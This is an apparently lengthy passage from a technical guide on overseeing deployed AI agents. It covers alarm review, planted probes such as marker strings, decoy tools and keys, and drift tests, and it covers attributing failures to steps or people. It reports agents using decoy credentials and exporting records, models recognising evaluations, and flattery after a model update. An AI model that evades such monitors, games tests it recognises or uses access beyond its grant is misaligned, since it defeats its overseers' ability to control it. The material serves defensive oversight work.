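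### How many alarms people can review

Human attention is likely to run out before computing power does. If each of the 1,009 daily alarms in the earlier example takes five minutes to review, the firm needs 84 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers, to find nine harmful runs. If it has enough staff to review only 200 alarms a day, and they take them in random order, they will find about 1.8 harmful runs a day. The firm then catches only 18% of harmful runs, even though the monitor flags 90% of them. The backlog also grows by about 800 alarms a day, so eventually someone will have to delete alarms unread or raise the threshold.

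The reviewers could instead start with the highest-scoring alarms, which helps if harmful runs tend to have the highest scores. Gao's AgentDojo results show that they may not, even when the AUROC is high.

Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of people who work in security operations centres experience burnout. Reviewing alerts about agents may be harder. When a bank's monitor flags a new client's application, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of banking as well as computers. Tired reviewers are also likely to start dismissing alerts without reading them, much as users come to approve permission prompts.

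One remedy, which Srikumar and Nguyen recommend, is to match monitoring to risk, so that an agent that summarises meeting notes is monitored much less than one that checks loan applications. Another is to remove the causes of needless alarms. OpenAI advises firms that use its coding agent to adjust the sandbox to allow common safe work, instead of teaching an automatic reviewer to keep approving the same harmless requests.

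A firm can also choose to miss some problems in return for fewer false reports. OpenAI accepted that its model for reviewing programmers' code would find slightly fewer faults, reasoning that people stop using a safeguard that is slow or noisy. This is sensible for code that other people will also check, but riskier when the monitor is the only safeguard. A bank's customers also can't choose which monitor protects them, whereas the programmers could ignore the reviewer.

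At any threshold, some harmful runs will raise no alarm, and reviewers will have trouble estimating how many. In the example, the monitor misses one harmful run a day among about 99,000 that raise no alarm. A team that read a random 300 of these each day would expect to find a harmful one about once every eleven months. A firm can learn much faster by planting cases whose right answers it already knows.

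### Blocking or later review

Blocking is the only way to prevent harm that nobody can undo, but every false alarm then interrupts someone's work. Let $q$ be the proportion of alarms that are real, $H$ the harm that blocking a bad action prevents, and $C$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile if

$$qH > (1-q)C$$

With 9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, blocking is justified only if a bad action does at least 111 times as much harm as an interruption. If interrupting a harmless run wastes ten minutes of an employee's time, the bad action would have to do more harm than losing about 18 hours of work. Disclosing a customer's account number could easily do that much harm, but a badly formatted report would not, so the firm could leave it for later review.

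A false alarm does less harm if the agent can carry on without a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent may take an action outside the sandbox. It approves around 99% of these requests. When it refuses one, the coding agent often finds a safer way to do the same work. Sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than when users approve actions themselves.

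A monitor that predicts failures accurately doesn't necessarily help when it intervenes. Gao cites research in which a monitor predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but the agents succeeded less often once the monitor was allowed to intervene. An agent interrupted halfway through a series of changes may leave things in a worse state than if it had finished. A firm should therefore compare the results of runs with and without blocking, as well as count the alarms, before it lets a monitor block actions.

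The firm can hold an action for review instead of blocking it or reviewing it the next day. For example, it could hold flagged emails for ten minutes while a person looks at them, or let the agent prepare a payment but not send it. The firm has to decide in advance whether the action goes ahead if nobody looks in time. The record should show whether the action went ahead, the monitor's score and threshold, the time of the alarm, who reviewed it and what they decided. Otherwise, an auditor who finds that a harmful email went out can't tell whether the monitor missed it, a reviewer dismissed the alarm, or the alarm was still waiting in the queue.

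## Testing a deployed agent with planted cases

A firm can find out what a monitor misses sooner by using behavioural probes than by reading random runs. A behavioural probe is a case with a known correct response that the firm plants in an agent's ordinary work. For example, the email firm could add a fictional customer to its database and send the agent a question from that customer about a late parcel. The correct response is an email that gives the delivery date and leaves out the account number. If the account number appears, the firm has found a fault without disclosing a real customer's data.

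Like planted cases, pre-release tests have known answers, but they take place before the agent has its final tools, instructions and data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that such tests can't cover everything, because agents choose their own steps and nobody can list all the possible sequences. Planted cases are also limited to what somebody thought of, but they test the agent as it currently runs. Passive monitoring covers real cases, for which nobody knows the right answer in advance. An activation probe only reads the model's internal states and doesn't involve planted cases.

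| Form | What the firm plants | What counts as failure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker string | a unique string in data the agent may read but shouldn't repeat | the string appears in an email or web request | someone entitled to the full record asked for it |
| Decoy | a tool or login that no legitimate task needs | the agent uses it | the agent took it for a quicker way to do its real task |
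| Reference task | the same task, repeated on a schedule | the outcome changes | random variation, or a change in a tool or database |
| Paired cases | two cases that differ in one irrelevant detail | the outcomes differ | random variation, or a detail that was relevant after all |

### Marker strings

*ContextLeak* (2025) describes three kinds of marker: random hexadecimal characters, rare words, and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west". Random characters are the easiest to interpret because a string of twelve has about 281 trillion possible values, so a match is almost certainly not a coincidence.

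The firm puts the marker in the fictional customer's record, lets the agent work, and searches everything the agent sends out. A model may copy a string imperfectly, so *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by agents, searches twice. The first search looks for an exact match, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. The second slides a window along the text and computes

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of single-character edits}}{\text{length of the longer string}}$$

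A copy of the benchmark's 28-character marker with one wrong character is still 96% similar to the original. Neither search would detect a disclosure if the agent gave the customer's details in its own words and left out the marker.

A match shows that the string reached the model, but not how. The benchmark's marker is in both a public repository and a private set of test cases, so a model that reproduces it may have trained on the public copy, or the private set may have leaked. To tell which, the maintainers would have to know whether the model's developers had access to the repository. A firm can avoid some of this ambiguity by using a different marker in each database and backup.

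Markers can also reduce the damage from a leak. The prototype in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the model only decoy credentials and keeps the real ones in the software that runs the tools. If the agent leaks a password, the password is useless and the firm learns of the leak.

An outsider can also plant a marker. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace an agent that sends someone unwanted messages when the recipient doesn't know whose it is. An authorised body sends the agent a message containing a distinctive code, such as `RMA-7T4Q19`, and asks the model's provider to search its logs for that code within a short period. A matching log entry links the agent to an account. The paper reports near-perfect detection when the agent's operator isn't trying to avoid it, but the method works only if a provider hosts the model, keeps the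 inputs and agrees to search them.

### Springdrift, and what happens when a probe fails

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent continuously for weeks, with probes built into its handling of incoming requests. For each request it probes, the software places new random strings in the model's context, then runs two probes. The hijack probe tests whether the model follows instructions hidden in the incoming text instead of its own. The leakage probe tests whether one of the random strings appears in the output. If either finds a problem, the software rejects the request before a language model scores it for safety.

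The probes need a working language model. If the model returns an error, Springdrift treats the result as inconclusive and lets the request continue to the later checks. After three consecutive probe failures, it warns the operator that the probes may no longer be working properly.

This keeps the agent running during a short outage, but some requests go through unprobed. The warning also requires three consecutive failures. If every second probe failed, half the requests would go unprobed without triggering it, so it would be safer to count failures over the past hour as well. Such failures are a practical concern, since 714 calls to language models timed out during Brady's 23-day deployment. However the firm handles unprobed requests, it should log "inconclusive" separately from "passed", or an auditor will count failed probes as clean results.

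Brady presents the deployment as a case study of one copy of the agent and one operator. It wasn't designed to measure how many attacks the probes catch. The paper traces one request in which neither probe detected an attack, which shows that the software ran but not that it would have caught an attack.

### Decoy tools and logins

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), a paper on detecting hidden instructions, describes a detector that uses decoy tools. The firm adds tools to the agent's list that do nothing and that no task requires, with names such as `admin_shell` and `system_key_dump`. The detector raises an alarm with confidence 1.0 if the agent calls one of these tools, and with confidence 0.95 if a decoy's name appears in the input text. The second alarm is much weaker evidence, since an employee might ask the agent what `admin_shell` is for.

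Munirathinam claims that a call to a decoy tool reveals an attack with 100% precision, because no innocent request leads to one. The paper supports this with an argument and 20 unit tests, which check that the code recognises a decoy's name in different frameworks' formats. The main experiments use text without tool calls, so they leave out the detector. As a result, nobody has shown how often real agents call these decoys, with or without an attacker.

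In *Optional Traps*, a lab study of decoy logins, Ghifiardi (2026) gave agents running small models access to a mock records service. In one test, an ordinary agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy key it found on a debugging page, and the software cut the agent off. Ghifiardi calls this a false positive because the agent wasn't an attacker, but a firm testing whether its own agent keeps to the login it was given would call it a real failure. The alarm shows that the agent used a key it shouldn't have, and the firm still has to find out why.

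The position of a decoy also matters. When Ghifiardi placed decoys beside a real leaked key, an attacking agent ignored them in both sessions, took the real key and exported the records in six calls. In a larger experiment, the decoy took the place of the leaked key:

| Debugging page | Sessions with records exported | Sessions in which the software cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
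| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented the exports just as well as replacing it with a decoy, but the decoy also revealed which agent had attempted an export. This suggests that a firm testing its own agent would do well to put the decoy where the agent will come across it during a normal task, because an agent that never sees the decoy will always pass.

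### Repeating tasks to detect drift

An agent's behaviour can change when someone updates its model, instructions or tools. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set. It measures drift as the share of cases whose outcome changes:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with case $x$, such as answering it, refusing it or referring it to a person. If 16 of 200 outcomes change after an update, drift is 8%. The changes may be improvements, so someone has to read those 16 cases. The measure also misses changes within an outcome. For example, if an agent used to send a harmless email and now sends one with an account number, both count as "answered".

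Some outcomes will differ even without an update, because models vary from one attempt to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore starts with a null test, which runs the same version twice and measures the difference. If the email firm's old version gave different outcomes on 5% of cases when run twice, most of the 8% could be noise.

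Kaplan altered two small open models by training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then tested the method on them. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested whether a model would decline resources or access that its task didn't need. In the null test, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points across 40 set-ups, and the difference was statistically significant in only two, as expected by chance. The 30 questions could reliably detect changes of about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and its settings. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many questions.

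A firm should also report drift separately for each kind of behaviour. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the model became clearly more self-interested, but the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change.

### Paired cases

Suppose the firm plants 100 pairs of refund requests that are identical except for the customer's name, which is A in one request and B in the other. The agent treats both customers alike in 88 pairs. In the other 12, customer A does worse ten times and customer B twice. If names made no difference, each of these 12 pairs would be equally likely to favour either customer. A split at least as uneven as ten to two would then occur only about 4% of the time, while a split of seven to five would be unremarkable.

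This calculation is called McNemar's test. It uses only the pairs in which the agent treated the two customers differently, so a firm that finds few such pairs needs a large number of pairs overall to get a useful result. The firm must also decide beforehand which differences count. Offering one customer a reply in another language may be reasonable, but refusing only that customer a refund is not. The firm should also vary the order of the two requests, in case the agent remembers the first when it handles the second.

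### How many probes are enough

The calculation for the number of harmless cases needed to set an alarm threshold also works for probes. If the probes are independent, 299 of them give a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. If all 299 come back clean, a firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

| Clean results | Failure rate is probably below | Time needed at ten probes a day |
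|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 2 days |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | 30 days |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 300 days |

With a 1% bound on the failure rate, a firm that does 1,000 runs a day could still have almost ten failures a day. One failure among the 300 probes would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The probes are often less independent than they look. A firm might write 50 tasks in six wordings each and count 300 probes, but an agent that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the others too. In Kaplan's data, such similarity increased the variance of comparisons by up to a factor of three. At that rate, 300 probes would give only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the bound would be about 3%. The bound also applies only to cases like the planted ones, so a firm can learn almost nothing about how the agent handles refunds from 300 questions about late parcels.

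### When an update voids the estimate

The 300 clean results apply only to the version that produced them. If the firm switches to a new model on day 31, it has to start counting again, because the new version might fail ten times as often. It doesn't have to wait a month to use the new version. Twenty-nine clean results on the first day would be enough to rule out a failure rate above 10%, and the firm could increase the agent's workload as more results came in. A firm that updates its agents every month will never be able to show a failure rate below 0.1% with ten probes a day.

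Firms may not know about an update, because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. Reference tasks should therefore run on a schedule as well as after known updates.

Even a change of settings can make the estimate invalid. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers to the questions about resources and access were indistinguishable. With reasoning switched off, the first model gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than the second. The experiment used a small model and an artificial kind of drift, so the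 effect may be weaker elsewhere. But firms do shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and a firm that does so should repeat its probes even if the model hasn't changed.

### Planted errors for human reviewers

People who approve an agent's actions need testing too, because their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's traces missed small errors with serious effects. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

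Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Screeners almost never see a bomb in an X-ray image, and people are worse at finding things that rarely occur. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. This gives screeners practice and feedback, and lets the airport measure how many of these images they detect. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

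In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), officers at one European airport found 88% of the planted threat images. When 51 of the officers rated 600 of the images, they judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for weapons added to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for weapons added to bags. If officers learn to spot the flaws, the detection rate overstates how many real threats they would find. The researchers still think the system serves its purpose, since officers found two-thirds of the images realistic.

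The email firm could plant drafts that contain a fictional customer's account number among those its employees review. The software must discard a planted draft even if the employee approves it, and should reveal the test immediately afterwards so that nobody wastes time on it. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted drafts, the score is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 97%, which is too wide to rank employees. If one real draft in 1,000 is bad and the firm plants one in 50, reviewers see bad drafts about 20 times as often as before. They will probably pay more attention, but the score then describes reviewers who expect planted drafts, and it may not hold if the firm stops planting them.

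Reviewers should agree to being tested with planted cases before the testing starts. The firm needs to tell them that some cases are planted, who will see the results and what may follow from a low score, though not which cases are planted. Airport officers know about the practice, since they receive feedback on it. But employees can't easily refuse their employer, so agreement alone gives them little protection. A promise not to discipline anyone on the basis of 20 planted drafts would protect them more. The firm also needs an employee's consent when it means to test only the agent but the planted case passes through that employee's approval screen.

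### Objections to planting cases

Probes may disrupt real work. A fictional order could reach the warehouse, so the firm needs to block every route from the fictional customer to the outside world before the test starts. An agent that takes a decoy may also lose access in the middle of a genuine task. Ghifiardi limited this problem by suspending only that agent, for 15 minutes.

The planted text can also affect the agent's other answers. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) reports that random strings in retrieved documents did not materially change the quality or speed of a model's ordinary answers. Longer text is riskier. When Kaplan put 100 harmful exchanges into a model's conversation, the model left 55 of 790 questions unanswered, compared with none after 100 correct exchanges. Short markers therefore seem safe to use in real runs, but elaborate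 planted histories should be kept to separate runs.

Probes also contaminate logs, because an auditor could mistake a planted disclosure for a real one, and planted cases distort any statistics computed from the log. An agent with a permanent memory, such as Springdrift's, might store the fictional customer as a fact and use it weeks later. The firm should keep a list of planted cases, with each run's identifier, where the agent can't read it, and timestamp a hash of the list before the cases begin. Without the timestamp, a firm could respond to a complaint by claiming that a real disclosure had been a test.

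Models can often tell when someone is testing them. Kaplan cites a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Kaplan's own questions closely resembled tests, but it is mildly reassuring that drift was no smaller on the most test-like questions than on the others. Probes copied from the firm's real cases should be harder to distinguish from ordinary work than questions from a published benchmark. A failure is informative even if the agent suspected a test, but a pass is weaker evidence, so the firm can check its passes against a random sample of real runs. If the agent never discloses an account number to fictional customers but does disclose one to real customers, the 1% bound doesn't apply to the real work.

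## Attribution reports: which step, agent or person caused the failure

Monitors and planted cases can show that an agent misbehaves, but not why a particular run went wrong. After the recipient's complaint, the firm needs an attribution report, which identifies the steps, agents, components or people that contributed to the disclosure and gives the supporting evidence.

### The decisive error

Researchers usually look for one mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a test. Take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, keep every earlier step as it was, and let the later steps follow from the correction. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone corrects agent $i$'s action at step $t$. The mistake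 passes the test if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z\big(\tau^{(i,t)}\big) = 0$$

Several mistakes in one run may pass. The decisive error is the earliest of them.

In the email run, suppose that the private detail was an account number, which draft 1 gave in digits and draft 2 spelled out in words. At least five corrections would probably have prevented the disclosure:

| Time | Correction | What would probably have followed |
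|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | the query asks only for the name and delivery status | the agent has no account number to disclose |
| 14:02:07 | draft 1 leaves out the number | the rule passes it and a harmless email goes out |
| 14:02:10 | draft 2 leaves out the number | a harmless email goes out |
| 14:02:10 | the content rule recognises numbers in words | the rule blocks draft 2, though the agent may try a third wording |
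| 14:02:13 | the employee rejects draft 2 | no email goes out |

If asking for an unnecessary field counts as a mistake, the decisive error is the query. Otherwise it is draft 1, which is an odd result because the rule blocked that draft before the recipient saw it.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead define the decisive step as the point at which failure became inevitable. They treat a run as recoverable as long as a later component is responsible for catching the mistake. In their example, an agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice, so they attribute the failure to the verifier. If the approving employee counts as a verifier, the decisive step in the email run is the approval. The same evidence therefore leads to a person being held responsible under this definition and a piece of software under the other.

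### When there are several causes

A report that names only one cause can lead the firm to choose the wrong remedy. If it names only the employee, the firm might retrain its reviewers but keep giving the agent account numbers it doesn't need. If it names only the agent, the firm might fail to examine the approval screen.

The replacement test can also find no decisive error. Suppose draft 2 contains the account number and the agent also attaches the whole customer record. If only one of these mistakes is corrected, the run still fails because of the other, so neither counts as decisive.

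One response is to divide the credit. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory and split a joint result among its contributors. Imagine adding the mistakes to a clean run one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one raises the chance of harm when it arrives. For two mistakes $a$ and $b$, where $v(S)$ is the chance of harm when only the mistakes in $S$ are present, the share of $a$ is

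$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{a\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{b\})\big]$$

| Two mistakes | Harm with only one of them | Harm with both | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad draft, careless approval | no | yes | 50% and 50% |
| number in the text, number in the attachment | yes | yes | 50% and 50% |

Although the shares are identical, the firm can prevent the harm in the first case by fixing either mistake, while in the second it has to fix both. Shares also shrink as mistakes accumulate. If harm required five mistakes together, each would get 20%, which looks minor even though correcting any one of them would have prevented the harm.

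An attribution report is more useful if it lists each contributing cause separately, with the change that somebody tested, the result, whether that change was enough by itself, and who could have made it in time. Sometimes the list has to include combinations of causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, might have combined to cause the problem.

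### Methods that read the log

The cheapest way to look for a decisive error is to give the log to a language model. Zhang and colleagues compared three procedures:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

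The second procedure, in which a model reads the log step by step, can stop too early. If the model wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, it has a 62% chance of stopping before it reaches a real mistake at step 20. Even a correct objection may concern a mistake that did no harm. The third procedure, binary search, takes about five decisions on a 29-step log, and one wrong decision makes it miss the right step. If each decision is 80% accurate, the search ends at the right step only 33% of the time.

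The researchers tested the procedures on Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer practical questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and sometimes had to settle disagreements by discussion. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent but only 14.2% for identifying the step, and some procedures did worse than random guessing.

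### Better traces and newer models

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the log. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full inputs, descriptions of the system, and a copy of the software that investigators can rerun.

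In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) later tested current models on part of Who&When. In the table, the best agent score and the best step score sometimes come from different models or methods.

| Test | Failures | Best agent accuracy | Best step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 results | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
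| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 220 | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full traces | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full traces and reruns | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, short transcripts, 2026 models | 63 | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long transcripts, 2026 models | 28 | 82.1% | 39.3% |

Fuller traces nearly doubled step accuracy on TraceElephant. Accuracy fell from 30% to 19% when Chen and colleagues removed only the inputs, and to 23% when they removed only the description of the system. The comparison somewhat favours full traces, because the annotators worked from them too. The result is still a good reason to record messages, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default. Reruns added much less, identifying the correct step in about six more of the 220 failures. The TraceElephant scores in the table assume that the investigator knows the right answer to the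 agents' task. Without that answer, step accuracy was 26% with full traces and 28% with reruns.

Newer models also seem to have made a large difference. On the long transcripts, which come from a carefully designed system called Magentic-One, the best step accuracy in 2025 was 8.8%, compared with 39.3% in the 2026 test. But the 2026 test used few transcripts (the percentages imply 63 short ones and 28 long ones), so the 95% intervals are wide, at about 40% to 64% for the short transcripts and 24% to 58% for the long ones.

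Accuracy at identifying the agent makes these methods look better than they are. On the long transcripts, Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 23 of 28 cases but the right step in only ten. In the other 13 cases where it had the right agent, it picked the wrong step, so a developer who followed its advice would have fixed the wrong thing. Some apparent errors may also be reasonable differences of opinion, because TraceElephant's annotators had an agreement score of 0.64 on steps before discussion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

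At this level of accuracy, a model's answer is useful for deciding where an investigator should start reading, but it is a poor basis for a finding. The model's confidence doesn't help much, because models tend to overestimate how well their evidence is corroborated.

### Trained attributors

A small model trained for the task may do better than a larger general one. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected runs from six agent frameworks and used them to produce more than 2,000 labelled failures. For failed runs, they had a model correct each step in turn, starting from the first, until a rerun succeeded. For successful runs, they corrupted one step and kept the run if it then failed. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on these failures, rewarding it for naming the right agent and the right step.

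On Who&When, the trained model scored up to 18.18% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger but now old model. The researchers also gave its diagnoses to existing multi-agent systems, which then performed 4.8% to 14.2% better. This gain is reassuring because it doesn't depend on whether the benchmark's labels are right.

The labels for failed runs can be wrong for two reasons. First, agents vary from one attempt to the next, so a rerun can succeed by luck. Suppose each rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding even if the correction is useless. If the real mistake is at step 8, the search has a 52% chance of stopping at one of the seven earlier steps. Second, the model that proposed the corrections could see the right answer to the task. It was told not to reveal the full solution, but even a hint at step 1 might make a rerun succeed when the original step 1 was fine.

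Planted mistakes avoid this problem because their position is known. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor to the original benchmark, with 12,326 failures, each made by adding one error to a successful run. Because every failure has exactly one cause, an attributor trained on them may blame a single cause even when there are several, as in the case of the disclosed email.

Zheng and colleagues trained activation probes on seven small open models to predict, from the model's internal state at the end of each step, whether that step was the decisive error. On short transcripts, the probes found the right step in 37% to 48% of cases, while the same models' written answers were right in 11% to 24% at best. The researchers conclude that the models contain information about the mistake that doesn't reach their answers. When they strengthened the connection between the parts of each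 model that attend to the failing step and the parts that produce the answer, the written answers were right in 22% to 38% of cases. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled transcripts from the same benchmark, and may partly have learned where annotators tend to place mistakes.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, need no labelled failures. They compare a model that has been through reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, with an earlier version of itself. The score for action $a$ in situation $s$ is

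$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the later and earlier versions give to the action, and $\beta$ is a constant. A low score marks an action that training made less likely. They report that this comes close to the step accuracy of a method trained for the purpose. It requires both versions of the model, though, and most providers don't release the earlier one. A low score also means only that such actions usually turned out badly in training, and the real cause of a particular failure may have been a step that normally works.

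### Following the links backwards

A provenance graph of the kind Wang and colleagues surveyed can narrow the search before anyone judges what caused the failure. An investigator starts from the account number in the sent email and follows the links back to draft 2, draft 1 and the query. The sentence about the late parcel has no path to the account number, so the investigator can ignore that sentence.

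The method depends on which links the graph records. If the graph records only where information came from, it leaves out the employee, who contributed no text but could have stopped the email. Approvals and rule checks therefore need links of their own. Even then, a path shows how one step could have affected another, but it doesn't show that the outcome would have been different without the earlier step.

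### Rerunning with one change

Finding out whether the outcome would have been different requires a rerun. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can't show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. For example, they cite a study of multi-agent systems in which poor verification was also frequent in successful runs. In their own analysis of a collection of attacks on agents, responses from outside services delivered 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also delivered the attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the first figure doesn't show that those services are especially dangerous.

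For the email run, a proper rerun would work as follows:

1. Restore the customer database, files and running programs to their state just before the step in question.
2. Give the agent the same history with one change, such as a customer record without the account number.
3. Let it continue, with a dummy mail server in place of the real one.
4. Repeat this many times, and also repeat the run without the change.
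5. Compare how often each version discloses the number.

Suppose the agent discloses the number in 14 of 20 unchanged reruns and in none of 20 reruns without the number in the record. Removing the number then reduces disclosure by an estimated 70 percentage points. A single rerun without the number would have provided very little evidence, because the agent avoids the disclosure in 30% of unchanged reruns. The unchanged reruns also show that the original disclosure was not a rare event.

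*Causal Agent Replay* instead has the agent take the step again and measures how the outcomes shift. This shows whether the original choice was unlucky. But if the agent would write the same bad draft every time, the outcomes don't shift, even though a correct draft would have prevented the harm. The investigator then needs to substitute a correct action, which the software also allows. Shah has validated the method only on synthetic cases.

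Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four ways to change an agent's history. An investigator can repair an error, insert one, replace part of the history with harmless text of the same length, or keep the words and change who appears to have written them. Changing the apparent author can have a large effect. In one experiment they cite, models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user or tool instead of their own earlier reasoning.

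If a mistake changed a file or database, the investigator should either restart from before the mistake or repair both the agent's history and the data. Repairing only the history produces a situation that could never have arisen, because the data still contains the effects of a mistake that the history no longer shows.

Restoring the earlier state exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each state five times and continued with a fixed procedure. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. When the researchers saved that too, all the differences disappeared.

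So agreement among copies doesn't prove they match the original. An investigator has to compare an unchanged rerun with the recorded run and report how often they agree. None of the rerun methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined included such a figure. Their experiment used no language model, and the final result was the same in all 24 states despite the differences, so it is unclear how often this problem leads to a wrong attribution. If a provider hosts the model, exact repetition may be impossible, and the investigator has to do many reruns and compare frequencies.

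Nobody can rerun the employee's decision. The firm could ask other reviewers to judge draft 2 with the original screen and with a fuller one, but that would test reviewers in general, and the firm could still only estimate what this employee would have done.

### Finding the author when the logs are gone

Sometimes only the final text survives, for instance after someone pastes several agents' work into a report. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose hiding each agent's identity in its choice of words. Each agent has a secret key. Whenever the model chooses a token, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to make some choices slightly more likely than others. A reader can't see the pattern, but an auditor with the keys can compute a score $x_j(a)$ for how well token $j$ fits agent $a$. The auditor then averages the score over a window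 of $w$ tokens:

$$f(t,a) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1} x_j(a)$$

The agent with the highest average probably wrote that passage, and a lasting change in the leader marks the boundary between two authors.

With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing ways of marking text assigned 74% to 84% correctly, and language models that only read the text got less than a third right. The marking had no significant effect on the models' accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics.

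Knowing who wrote a passage is only a first step towards knowing who caused a failure. The researchers damaged the transcripts in Who&When and asked a model, reading all at once, to name the responsible agent:

| Transcript | Right agent without the signal | Right agent with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Boundaries between turns scrambled | 24.5% | 36.7% |
| Agents' names removed | 4.2% | 24.5% |

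Removing the names more than halves the accuracy even with the signal. The improvement from 4.2% to 24.5% overstates the benefit of the signal, because without it the model had no names to choose from. Guessing from a list of Magentic-One's five agents would be right 20% of the time. Step accuracy barely changed, at 9.7% without the signal and 10.7% with it.

The method requires every agent to add the signal honestly, and heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal. The researchers didn't test deliberate removal or forgery. In the email case, the method might distinguish the email agent's words from the records agent's if the passages were long enough. It couldn't recover the query, the blocked draft or the approval, so it is a last resort for firms that failed to keep better records.

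### Classes of cause, and the records each one needs

An engineer who knows the decisive step, for example that draft 2 disclosed the number, still needs to know why it happened before deciding what to change. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods from aviation and other fields that treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and they sort the causes of agent incidents into three classes.

| Class | What it covers | Possible example in the email run | Records that help |
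|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | training data and methods, standing instructions, the harness | the content rule recognises only digits | versions, change logs, logs of the harness's components |
| Contextual factors | the task, the tools, the information available | the agent's credential exposes a field it doesn't need | prompts, tool results, permissions, the tool's state before and after |
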